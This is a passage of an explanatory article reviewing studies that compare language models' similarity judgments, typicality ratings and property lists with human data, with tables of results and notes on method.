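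The 66-dimensional embedding predicted 64.1% of new choices correctly. Guessing would get 33.3%, and the noise ceiling was about 68%, depending on the sample used to estimate it. Zheng and colleagues calculated the ceiling by repeating the same triplets with many people and averaging the share who gave the most popular answer. No single set of predictions can beat that share. Individuals were far more consistent with themselves, giving the same answer 86% of the time when Hebart and colleagues repeated a triplet. Memory probably helped, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later, but much of the apparent noise seems to be stable disagreement between people, as in the study by Marti and colleagues.

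### Aligning two embeddings

Researchers can't compare two embeddings number by number. Dimension 1 may mean "animal" in one and nothing recognizable in the other, and turning a whole map around changes none of the distances on it. *Procrustes alignment*, named after a bandit in Greek myth who stretched or cut his guests to fit the bed, handles this more gently. It rotates one embedding, shifts it and rescales it evenly until its points lie as close as possible to the corresponding points of the other. In symbols, with X the human embedding and Y the model's, it finds the rotation or reflection R, the scale ρ and the shift γ that minimize

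‖X − (ρYR + 1γᵀ)‖²,

the sum of squared distances between matching points. Here 1 is a column of ones, which applies the same shift to every concept. The score is then

R² = 1 − (squared distances left after alignment) / (squared distances of the human points from their own center).

An R² of 1 means that the maps have the same shape. If the human points have a total squared distance of 100 from their center and a squared error of 51 remains after alignment, R² is 0.49. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.70, so an R² of 0.49 does not indicate a worse match than an RSA correlation of 0.64.

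Because the rotation is fitted to the data, even unrelated embeddings score somewhat above zero, especially when there are many dimensions and few concepts. Shuffling the concept names and aligning again gives an estimate of this chance score. The choice between RSA and Procrustes seems to matter less. Studdiford and colleagues scored their models with both and with a third measure, centered kernel alignment, and the scores correlated across models at 0.97 or more.

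As a rough guide, an embedding of n concepts in d dimensions needs n · d · log₂(n) triplets. Studdiford and colleagues wanted a 30-dimensional embedding of 128 concepts from THINGS, which requires about 128 × 30 × 7 = 26,880 triplets. They collected 35,000 from each model to be safe.

### Does a model give the same structure in every task?

If a similarity structure belongs to a person's concepts, different tasks should reveal roughly the same structure. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing three structures for 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. The first came from 18 Americans who each answered 200 triplet questions, the second from ten who rated all 435 pairs, and the third from properties that Dutch-speaking students in Belgium had listed years earlier. The squared Procrustes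 correlations, which can be read like R², were 0.96 between properties and triplets, 0.84 between properties and pairwise ratings, and 0.72 between triplets and pairwise ratings.

They gave the same tasks to GPT-3, then one of the strongest models. The table shows how much of the variance in each human structure GPT-3's answers explained.

| GPT-3's task | Human properties | Human triplets | Human pairwise ratings |
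|---|---|---|---|
| Triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Pairwise ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3 appeared fairly human-like when judged by triplets alone, but not when judged by ratings alone. Suresh and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 may have no stable conceptual "core" behind its answers.

GPT-3's pairwise ratings were the outlier. Its triplet judgments agreed with its own property judgments at 0.72, as high as the weakest agreement between two human structures. Rating pairs one by one may be a bad way to question a model. A person who rates 435 pairs in a row develops a sense of what deserves a 5, but a model given each pair in a new conversation has no other pairs to compare it with.

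The human agreement of 0.96 may also be less impressive than it looks, because this test has the hammer problem on a larger scale. Of the 435 pairs, 225 combine a tool with a reptile or amphibian. The human structures from triplets and ratings separated living from nonliving things sharply but showed little detail within each group. People who agreed that animals such as cobras are unlike tools such as chisels, but agreed on little else, could still have produced very similar maps.

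Reasoning step by step before answering brought some models closer to people. It made only some more consistent across tasks, and none as consistent as the human participants. The study's results for the models it tested are now mainly of historical interest, but its use of several tasks is still worth copying, because a similarity score from one task may reflect the prompt as much as the model.

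### How close is the match?

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) repeated the large THINGS experiment with models in place of people. They collected 4.7 million triplet judgments on all 1,854 objects and fitted embeddings to the judgments. Their paper, *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, an early Google model that also accepts pictures.

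The resulting embeddings had 66 dimensions, like the human one, and most were easy to interpret. One tracked whether an object was an animal, and another whether it had a fine-grained pattern. The matching number is weak evidence of matching concepts, because the count depends partly on the number of triplets used. The human embedding went from 49 dimensions to 66 when Hebart and colleagues added data, and the model study used about as many triplets as that larger dataset. The dimensions' interpretability is stronger evidence, since the method doesn't require them to make sense to a human reader.

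Du and colleagues also found that the model embeddings aligned strongly with activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. This is evidence that the embeddings capture something people's brains also track. But these areas respond very differently to broad categories, so an embedding that separates people, animals and scenery should match them to some extent even if it gets finer distinctions wrong. The researchers describe the model representations as similar to human ones but "not identical".

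*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how large the gap is by studying activations in Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The researchers used the base version, which had learned only to continue text. Each prompt listed descriptions followed by the words they describe, then ended with a new description, so that the natural continuation was the missing word. For example, a description of Earth's natural satellite should lead to "moon". The researchers took the model's activations for the new description as its representation of the concept. Starting from a description avoids the ambiguity of a word like "bat".

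With 24 examples in the prompt, the model produced exactly the right word 89% of the time. The similarity structure in its activations also stabilized as examples were added. Its correlation with the structure from a 120-example prompt was 0.80 with one example and about 0.97 with 24 or more. Internal measures therefore depend on the prompt too, at least when the prompt is short.

Xu and colleagues made two comparisons with human similarity judgments. The first used SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people have rated for similarity. Older word embeddings do poorly on it because they tend to score associated words, such as "coffee" and "cup", as similar. Llama's activations correlated with the human ratings at 0.776, compared with 0.464 for FastText, an older embedding.

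The second comparison used the THINGS triplets. The accuracies are easier to interpret as shares of the possible improvement over guessing, (accuracy − 33.3) / (67.7 − 33.3), where 33.3% is the accuracy of guessing and 67.7% is the noise ceiling.

| Source of the similarities | Accuracy | Share of achievable gain |
|---|---|---|
| FastText word vectors | 43.5% | 30% |
| Vectors for separate word senses | 49.7% | 48% |
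| Llama 3 70B activations | 52.4% | 56% |
| Embedding fitted to human triplets | 64.1% | 90% |

At 52.4%, Llama thus achieves a little over half the gain that a perfect model could. It does only slightly better than the word-sense vectors, which come from a much simpler method. Yet the same activations predict the right broad category, such as food or animals, for 90.6% of the objects. Evidently, activations can capture broad categories while missing much of the finer similarity between objects.

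The errors were concentrated where people had judged by color or texture. Xu and colleagues connect this with research on people blind from birth, whose knowledge of color differs markedly from that of sighted people. They suggest that text may convey these properties inefficiently or not at all. The materials may also explain some of the errors, since the participants saw photographs and the model got written descriptions. A fair ceiling would be based on people's judgments of the same descriptions, and it could well be lower than 67.7%.

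The activations may also contain knowledge that an overall similarity score doesn't fully reflect. Xu and colleagues used them to predict human ratings on 52 category-feature pairs, such as the speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.817. A model can therefore represent speed well but give it less weight than people do in overall similarity. People might also give speed less weight if a different third item in the triplet drew their attention to another feature.

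The brain data show a similar division. Hebart and colleagues had scanned three people as they viewed photographs of THINGS objects. Llama's activations and the human triplet embedding explained much of the same activity in higher visual areas, which respond to what an object is. In early visual areas, which process simpler features, the human embedding explained more than Llama's activations did.

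### Instruction tuning and size

To find out which kinds of model come closest to people, Studdiford and colleagues aligned the embedding from each of their 77 open models with the one from the 4.7 million human judgments. R² ranged from 0.025 for the worst model to 0.492 for the best, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The strongest predictor of a high score was *instruction tuning*, further training that teaches a base model to follow requests. The scores for Google's Gemma 3 family show the effect clearly:

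| Parameters | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 0.092 | 0.085 |
| 4 billion | 0.147 | 0.438 |
| 12 billion | 0.127 | 0.431 |
| 27 billion | 0.143 | 0.460 |

A good part of the gain from instruction tuning more likely comes from better question answering than from a reorganization of how the model represents concepts such as lions and banjos. If a base model often ignores the question or favors the first option, its answers yield a noisy embedding, and R² is low whatever conceptual structure it has learned. The results from Llama 3 70B support this explanation, since it was also a base model and its activations contained a good deal of human-like structure. Tuning may also change the conceptual structure itself, since Studdiford and colleagues found that it drew items of the same category closer together. Researchers can distinguish noise from a different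 conceptual structure by checking how well the model's embedding predicts the model's own held-out answers. If it predicts them well and R² is still low, the model has a consistent structure that differs from the human one.

Size had a weaker effect. Across all the models, R² correlated with the number of parameters at 0.45, but size explained nothing further in a regression that included every feature of the models. Instruction tuning, the width of the network's layers and the length of text it could handle still mattered. Wider networks also tend to be larger, so the regression doesn't prove that size is irrelevant. Among the tuned Gemma 3 models, the score rises fivefold between 270 million and 4 billion parameters, then hardly moves, which suggests a threshold.

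Some of the remaining gap arises because the models judged words without pictures. In THINGS, "bow" means the knot in a shoelace, but a model could reasonably think of archery. Words with several meanings matched the human data less well, while concrete words and typical members of a category matched better. The models also did better on furniture and containers than on animals and food. Without an R² for people who answer the same word-only questions, it is hard to know how far above 0.492 a model could score.

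### Why studies disagree about size

Some other researchers have found that larger models match people better, while others have found no improvement or a slightly worse match. Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what they measured.

Similarity judgments can be measured by prompting a model for ratings or by comparing its internal activations. A larger model usually interprets the prompt better, which raises its score even if its concepts are no closer to people's. Internal measures avoid this problem, but their results depend on the layer used. Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, compared models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on nine sets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They averaged the activations in each model's final layer, and the larger models generally scored slightly lower. The researchers point out that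 larger models may hold more of the meaning in their middle layers. The final layer is an odd place to look for a concept because it has to prepare the next word. Testing only one layer can't show whether a model represents the meaning less well or represents it in a different layer.

The result also depends on which aspects of meaning the test covers. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions, then used RSA to compare how the dimensions related to one another. Similarity to people rose with the models' estimated size, though size rank explained only 16% of the variance. Larger models' ratings were also closer to people's on individual dimensions, except for emotion and animacy (how alive or agent-like a thing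 is), which showed no reliable improvement. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues tested about 4,442 concepts and found that models did well on features that don't depend on the senses or movement and poorly on those that do. A test with many words for tastes and textures will therefore show lower alignment for the same model than a test about time and causes.

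It is also unclear what "size" stands for in these comparisons. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its GPT models, so Hong and colleagues ranked them by outside estimates. All four later models clearly beat GPT-3.5, so the trend could depend largely on that one older model. In their study of figurative language, Bollepally and colleagues compared Gemma models with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters and found no consistent gain. But these models came from three successive generations, Gemma 2, 3 and 4, with different training, and the last two are nearly the same size. The averages also hide large changes in both directions. Gemma 4 matched people's similarity structure better than Gemma 3 on sarcasm (0.71 against 0.59) and Gen Z slang (0.69 against 0.43), while the match on emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the three generations.

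Studies also conflict on whether the ability to process images brings models closer to human judgments. Xinhua (2025), the Chinese news agency, reported that in the work by Du and colleagues, models that also handle images matched human choices more consistently. Studdiford and colleagues found no benefit from training on images, and even a disadvantage once they controlled for other features. However, they tested few image-trained models and gave them only words, not pictures.

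### What researchers have tried on newer models

Most of the detailed evidence comes from older models, including GPT-3, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which are several generations behind, and Llama 3, which dates from 2024. The newest model in these studies of object similarity is GPT-5.4, which Studdiford and colleagues added to see how a model with high scores on ordinary benchmarks would do. Several much smaller open models matched human judgments better than GPT-5.4 did. So did some models that scored far lower on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks on which GPT-5.4 scores 90.9%. Even FastText's fixed word vectors did notably well. These results make it unlikely that the similarity score is just another measure of general ability. They also suggest that a good part of how people judge similarity between everyday objects can be recovered from simple patterns in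 which words occur together.

One result for one new model, on 128 objects, is weak evidence about current systems. The GPT-5.4 test used only triplets, so it can't show whether the model would give the same structure in a pairwise rating task, where GPT-3 did very badly. None of these studies examines the activations of a leading commercial model, and outside researchers generally can't, because the developers don't release them. Gemma 4 is open, so researchers could examine its activations, but Bollepally and colleagues tested only its ratings of figurative sentences. Repeating the check across tasks would be easier, because the triplets and pairwise ratings that Suresh and colleagues used come to about 4,000 short questions per model.

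## Comparing typicality ratings

A similarity score for a mixed set of concepts mostly reflects easy contrasts, such as birds versus hammers. Typicality ratings avoid this by comparing members of a single category. A model might rate how good an example of "bird" each of fifty birds is, so distinguishing birds from tools wouldn't raise its score.

### Graded members and uncertain borders

In 1975 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch published ratings of 565 items in ten categories. She had asked 209 native English speakers how good an example of its category each item was, from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). They rated robins and canaries as better examples of birds than penguins and emus, and chairs and sofas as better examples of furniture than clocks and vases.

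Typicality also affects how people use a concept, as Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) explain in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* People are quicker to confirm that a typical member belongs to its category, and they learn a category faster from typical examples. They are also more willing to believe that all birds have an unfamiliar property after hearing that robins have it than after hearing that penguins do.

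Typicality ratings don't show where a category ends. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave 30 students 540 pairs, such as "apple–fruit", and asked them in two separate sessions whether each item belonged to the category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but disagreed about intermediate items such as bookends. According to a textbook passage quoted in the essay *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, they changed 22% of their answers about intermediate items between sessions, and under 3% of those about the clearest ones. Carelessness would have affected the clear items too, so the students seem to have been unsure where the categories ended. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are "fuzzy sets" without clear boundaries.

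A model whose concepts matched people's should rate some members of a category as more typical than others and show some uncertainty about borderline cases. Most studies of language models have tested only the differences in typicality.

The gradient also depends on where and when people live. *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories* (Banks and Connell, 2022) describes a comparison of Scottish and American volunteers who listed members of twelve categories. Naming frequencies in the two countries correlated at 0.61 to 0.88 for colors, musical instruments and four other categories, but at −0.06 to 0.29 for birds, sports, clothing and occupations. The dances Americans named most often also changed, from the waltz and the frug in 1969 to ballet and the tango in 2004.

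### Three ways to get a score from a model

**Sentence probability.** The researcher gives the model the start of a sentence and records how probable it makes the category name:

score(robin) = log P("bird" | "A robin is a").

Misra and colleagues predict the category from the item, rather than the item from the category, so that a common word such as "chicken" doesn't score well just because it is common. One weakness is that the sentence can reasonably continue with words other than the category. After "A penguin is a", a model may assign a high probability to "flightless", which lowers the probability of "bird" even if the model represents penguins as typical birds.

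One internal measure of typicality is the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for "robin" and "bird". Its weakness is that a word's vector reflects everything the model has learned about the word. The vector for "orange" reflects the color as well as the fruit, and "bird" may lie close to "nest" and "cage", which are not birds.

Heyman and Heyman (2023), in *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection*, asked ChatGPT directly for typicality ratings. Their prompt gave a scale from 1 ("not at all typical") to 7 ("extremely typical"), named a category and listed its members. This is close to the task that people did. Because the model gets the whole list at once, it can compare the items with each other before rating them. As with any elicited measure, the answers still depend on the wording.

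### The method decides the result

Misra and colleagues compared Rosch's typicality ratings with sentence probabilities from small models of the time, including GPT-2 and BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. The correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. A baseline that only counted sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia did nearly as well as some of the models, so part of this modest agreement comes from simple patterns of wording. The researchers also tested inference by measuring how probable "All birds can dax" became after "Robins can dax", where "dax" is a made-up word. Typical birds raised the probability more than atypical ones, but the match with people was again modest.

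In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) measured cosines in more than 40 models, with up to 72 billion parameters. They combined Rosch's data with McCloskey and Glucksberg's to get 1,049 items in 34 categories. Most of the correlations were lower than those Misra and colleagues had found four years earlier, although many of the models were far larger than GPT-2.

| Study | Method | Models | Correlation with people |
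|---|---|---|---|
| Misra and colleagues | Sentence probability | GPT-2, BERT and others | 0.24 to 0.41 |
| Shani and colleagues | Cosine | More than 40 open models | Mostly below 0.2 |
| Heyman and Heyman | Direct rating | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | About 0.6 on average |

These studies differ in their models and partly in their human data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the method. *Uncovering the Semantics of Concepts Using GPT-4* (Le Mens, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) provides a fairer comparison because it scores several methods against the same human ratings. About ten people rated each of 1,000 book descriptions for how typical the book was of the mystery genre. Half the books were mysteries.

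| Model and method | All books | Mysteries only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct rating | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| BERT fine-tuned on 680,000 texts, probability of the genre | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5, direct rating | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, cosine | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| BERT without fine-tuning, cosine | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| A smaller GPT-3 model, direct rating | −0.06 | 0.00 |

BERT's cosine score alone would suggest that the model contained no information about mysteries. Fine-tuning certainly added some, but a score of 0.87 would be surprising if BERT had none to begin with. Direct ratings can fail too. The smaller GPT-3 model scored about zero, perhaps because it couldn't follow the request. All the other scores are lower in the second column, which leaves out the easy contrast between mysteries and other books.

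Le Mens and colleagues also guarded against memorized ratings by testing GPT-4 on tweets written after its training data ended. They asked it how typical tweets by members of the US Congress were of each party. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.85 for the Democrats and 0.78 for the Republicans. Within a single party's tweets, the correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.81.

### Do models lack the structure, or does the cosine miss it?

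Shani and colleagues also used a standard program to sort each model's vectors into clusters, then compared the clusters with the human categories. They scored the match with adjusted mutual information, which measures how much information an item's cluster gives about its category. The score is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match, and it reached about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Since the same models had low correlations with human typicality ratings, the researchers argue that language models learn the broad categories but miss the prototype structure inside them, storing only "flatter statistical associations".

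The cosine measure doesn't support a claim that broad. Word2Vec, an embedding method from 2013, scored 0.35 to 0.44 on the three human datasets, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.12 to 0.16. If the cosine measured how well a system grasps typicality, these scores would mean that Word2Vec understands birds and furniture better than a modern language model does. More likely, the scores differ because the two kinds of vector have different functions. Word2Vec's vectors are its final output, whereas a chatbot's input embeddings are processed by dozens of later layers. Llama also splits the average item in this test into about two pieces, so the researchers had to average the vectors of those pieces.

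The paper is also inconsistent about how much category information these input embeddings contain. Its main text gives an average category score of about 0.45, but its detailed table puts Llama 3.1 70B below 0.04 on every dataset. If the table is right, the input embeddings barely separate fruit from furniture, so we shouldn't expect them to separate typical fruits from atypical ones.

Shani and colleagues also looked at later layers, which partly answers this objection, and the typicality correlations there were generally even lower. But they chose the layer that best separated the categories, and a layer that places all the birds close together may do so by shrinking the differences that typicality depends on. It would be better to choose the layer that best predicts typicality for some categories and then test it on the others. It is also unclear what they measured, because the main text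 describes the cosine between an item and its category's name, while the table captions describe the cosine between an item and the center of its cluster. The center is closer to what psychologists mean by a prototype, and the two measures could rank items quite differently.

Most importantly, the study never asked any of its models for a rating. Collecting direct ratings and cosines for the same items from one open model could settle much of the question. If the ratings matched people's and the cosines didn't, the network would have to contain knowledge that the cosines didn't capture. Xu and colleagues' work on Llama 3 70B suggests that this would happen, since a readout fitted to the model's activations predicted human ratings of features such as animals' speed very well.

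In defense of Shani and colleagues, good ratings may show only that a model can talk about typicality, since plenty of textbooks mention that robins are typical birds. This is a reason to repeat the "dax" test with current models, because it checks whether typicality affects what a model infers when nobody has mentioned it.

### How good are direct ratings?

The average is 0.6, but results differ greatly between categories. Heyman and Heyman compared ChatGPT's ratings with two sets of human ratings, one from Dutch-speaking psychology students and one from younger and older English speakers.

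| Category | Dutch speakers | Younger English speakers | Older English speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Vegetables | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Musical instruments | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Average of all categories tested | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

They also treated ChatGPT as another participant and checked how well each participant's ratings matched the group average. For birds, ChatGPT's ratings matched less closely than those of any of the 28 students, but for musical instruments they matched more closely than any student's. Across the categories, its agreement was slightly below the human average.

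ChatGPT's bird ratings were less stable than most, with a correlation of 0.69 between two sessions, but correcting for this would raise their correlation with human ratings only from 0.19 to about 0.23. The choice of human raters probably explains more of the weak match. Bird ratings were among those that differed most between Scotland and the United States, and ChatGPT, which learned mostly from English text, matched English speakers' bird ratings much better than Dutch speakers'. Even with English speakers, though, the correlation was a fairly weak 0.46.

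*Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (2025) compares typicality ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with people's ratings across languages. Gupta, Haarer and colleagues translated the prompts, told the model to answer as a 35-year-old living in the relevant country, and averaged ten ratings per item. Over eight categories, the model's rankings correlated with people's at 0.74 in French, 0.69 in English, 0.46 in German, 0.44 in Spanish and 0.17 in Portuguese.

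These figures don't rank how well the model understands each culture, because the human data were lists of the members people named, not ratings, and the methods varied. The German lists came from 20 people with no time limit, and the Portuguese lists came from children as young as three. The children's age can't fully explain the poor Portuguese match, though, because the model's Portuguese ratings also matched the adults in other countries poorly.

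The Spanish and German results may be more worrying. When prompted in either language, the model gave ratings that correlated with Americans' at over 0.58, higher than with Spaniards' or Germans'. The model seems to apply an American idea of typicality in both languages. But the comparisons across languages used only items that appeared in all five lists, often about ten per category, and these well-known items may be easier to rank. Rescoring the Spanish and German matches on the same items would show whether the model's ratings are really closer to Americans'.

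Newer studies have mostly tested judgments related to typicality. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) had models rate how likely a member of a category is to have some feature, and how strongly the feature indicates the category. A typical bird tends to have features that are common among birds and rare elsewhere, so both judgments plausibly contribute to typicality. Across 64 sentences, individual models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.38 to 0.85 on the first question and 0.34 to 0.77 on the second. Agreement is weaker for typical events. In *Hey, guess what* (2026), only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning got above a kappa of 0.4 on both kinds of item.

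Models also do worse on narrower categories. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, then gave open models the same task. The models' answers aligned poorly with people's, and some of the kinds they listed don't exist. Llama 3.1 70B did best, but about 18% of its answers never occurred in a large collection of Italian text. It extended real names, such as "Douglas fir", into invented ones, such as "white Scotch fir". Rating tasks can't reveal that models invent kinds, because the items are supplied.

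### Matching the favorite and missing the spread

Researchers can also ask people and models to name a member of a category instead of rating a list. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to recent ones such as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. "Oak" made up 95% of their answers to the tree request, but it was the first answer of only 31% of people in a published American survey.

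The same thing happened in most of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare with people. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. The models also rarely gave some answers that people give often. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people but accounted for only 3 of 828 model answers.

A model can do this and still rank trees exactly as people do. Suppose that 40% of people name oak first, 30% maple, 20% pine and 10% birch. Now raise each share to the tenth power and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%:

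| Tree | People | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Oak | 40% | 94.6% |
| Maple | 30% | 5.3% |
| Pine | 20% | 0.1% |
| Birch | 10% | Almost 0% |

Both columns have the same order, so the Spearman correlation between them is 1. Yet about a hundred in a thousand people would name birch, while the model would probably never name it in a thousand runs. Typicality studies nearly always report correlations, which can't detect this kind of difference if the order stays the same. A researcher who cares about the spread has to compare the distributions directly.

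Parikh's results from open models suggest that something like this sharpening happens in training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the 105 models' favorite rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after the first stage of fine-tuning. The base model already ranked that favorite first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories. Fine-tuning didn't raise this figure, but it put more probability on a choice the model already preferred. Some of the rise also came from the model learning to answer the question at all.

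Sharpening explains only part of the difference between models and people, because they often have different favorites. When Parikh gave each model one vote, the winner matched the human favorite in only 5 of 14 categories. The models' votes were as varied as about 2.2 equally common answers, compared with 8.9 for people.

The comparison is rough. The human answers came from American undergraduates around 2004, who listed as many members of each category as they could, and Parikh used the first item on each list. Small changes in wording can also change the answers a lot. Asked for a gemstone, the models split between diamond, sapphire, ruby and emerald, but when an earlier panel of 44 models had to name "a precious stone", 88% of the answers were diamond. The answers also reflect more than typicality. Two thirds of the students answered "a country" with the United States, presumably because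 they lived there and not because they thought it an especially good example of a country, while the models named it in two of 820 answers.

### Odd numbers and the membership rule

Even if a model matched people's typicality ratings and their spread perfectly, it might not draw the category's boundary where people do. The best-known argument for this is in *What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983), which repeated Rosch's rating experiment with ordinary categories such as fruit and vehicles, and added four with exact definitions: odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure. People rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

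In a second experiment, people also confirmed the better examples faster, as they do with birds. The third experiment ruled out the possibility that people were confused about odd numbers. Armstrong and colleagues asked new participants whether being an odd number is a matter of degree. The participants said it isn't, but still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

A whole number is odd if dividing it by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, so 447 is exactly as odd as 3. The ratings must reflect something else, perhaps how familiar a number is or how easy it is to check. A model could reproduce them by learning which numbers people find familiar, without learning the rule. A simple calculator program, on the other hand, can classify both numbers correctly without rating 3 as a better odd number than 447. Agreement on typicality, whether high or low, therefore doesn't settle whether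 a model and people share a rule. This is another problem for Shani and colleagues' conclusion, because even if their models lacked the human typicality gradient, they could still apply "bird" to exactly the right animals.

Armstrong and colleagues sketch a theory to explain their results, in which a concept has a core that determines what belongs to it and a separate procedure for quickly identifying likely members. Typicality comes from the procedure. The core of "odd number" is the arithmetical definition, but it is much harder to say what the core of "bird" would be, and the researchers doubt that any list of features could describe most mental categories.

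Prototype theorists, who hold that people classify things by their similarity to a central example, can reasonably reply that graded typicality and fuzzy membership are separate effects. A penguin can be a poor example of a bird and still definitely be one. The theory can therefore be true even though people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others. Those ratings show only that graded typicality doesn't establish a fuzzy border. The evidence for fuzzy borders comes from people who change their minds about whether bookends are furniture.

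Another reply is that odd numbers are a special case because people are taught their definition at school, whereas nobody is taught a definition of furniture. Hampton (1998) reanalyzed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that more people accepted an item as a category member the more typical it was, with acceptance rising steeply around a threshold. Typicality therefore does carry information about membership in everyday categories.

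This reply is persuasive about people, but it is less useful for testing a model. Suppose membership is just typicality above some threshold. Two systems both rate a chair at 9.5 out of 10 as furniture, a lamp at 7, bookends at 5 and a cucumber at 1. If one system counts everything above 4 as furniture and the other everything above 6, they disagree about bookends even though their ratings are identical. A correlation is even less informative, since it ignores the overall level of the ratings.

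Hampton also found items that didn't fit the curve. Some were unfamiliar, and some were merely associated with the category. In biological categories, an item could also look like a member without being one, as a whale looks like a fish. Ben might rate the whale 3 out of 10 as a fish because he thinks it is a strange fish that breathes air. Ana might also give it 3, because she thinks it isn't a fish but is shaped like one. The whale is the only animal they classify differently, and a typicality test that included it could still miss the difference. An easy remedy is to ask for a yes-or-no answer about membership alongside each rating, include plenty of borderline items, and ask people and models the same questions twice.

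## Comparing the properties listed for each concept

Asking people and models to list a concept's properties gets closer to the reasons for their similarity and typicality ratings. If people's lists for whales include "breathes air" and a model's list includes "has gills", a researcher can see exactly where they differ.

### How researchers make property norms

People first read a word and list properties of the thing it names. For the Leuven norms, which researchers at a Belgian university published in 2008, 1,003 participants each listed ten properties for each of six to ten words from a set of 295 animals and artifacts.

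Next, the researchers merge answers that mean the same thing, which requires judgment. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, give the example of a coconut that some people call hairy and others furry. If these are merged into one property, a hairy ape and a furry rabbit also count as more similar.

Some studies then add verification, in which raters say whether each property is true of each concept, because people leave out most of what they know when listing properties. For example, they list "has a long neck" for giraffes and swans but for little else. When asked, most agree that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello have long necks too.

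Verification also takes the most work. *Human-Machine Cooperation for Semantic Feature Listing* (Mukherjee, Suresh and Rogers, 2023) reports that the Leuven raters checked 764 properties for 129 animals and 1,262 for 166 artifacts. With four raters per concept-property pair, that comes to about 1.2 million judgments. The other main human datasets, McRae (541 concepts) and CSLB (638), record how many people named each property but don't include ratings for every pair.

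The result is a table with a row for each concept and a column for each property. A cell holds 1 if the property is true of the concept and 0 if it isn't. Here is an invented piece of one, turned on its side to fit:

| Property | Robin, listed | Penguin, listed | Robin, verified | Penguin, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has feathers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| has a beak | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| lays eggs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
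| can fly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has a red breast | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| is black and white | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For ones and zeros, the cosine similarity of two concepts is

shared properties / √(properties of the first × properties of the second).

The similarity between robins and penguins is 1/√(4 × 4) = 0.25 using the listed properties and 3/√(5 × 5) = 0.60 using the verified ones, although no one's knowledge of birds changed. Errors can also raise the similarity. If a rater also wrongly accepted that robins swim and penguins fly, it would rise to 5/6, or 0.83.

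Comparing the property lists for every pair of concepts produces a similarity table, which researchers can compare with any other using representational similarity analysis (RSA). They can also compare two property tables cell by cell to test which properties a model assigns to each concept.

### Lists from GPT-3

In *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, Hansen and Hebart (2022) had GPT-3 list properties for all 1,854 THINGS objects. Each prompt contained three example questions, such as "What are the properties of a chair?", with answers taken from the McRae norms, followed by a question about a new object. The researchers repeated this 30 times with different examples and treated the runs much like 30 participants. A program then split up compound answers, merged synonyms and dropped rare properties. This left about 67 properties per object, compared with 13 in the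 McRae norms and 36 in the CSLB norms.

The similarity test covered only the 317 concepts that appear in all three sets (GPT-3, CSLB and McRae). Similarities from GPT-3's lists correlated with human similarity scores at 0.62, compared with 0.63 for CSLB and 0.56 for McRae. GPT-3's lists and CSLB's explained mostly the same variation in the human scores.

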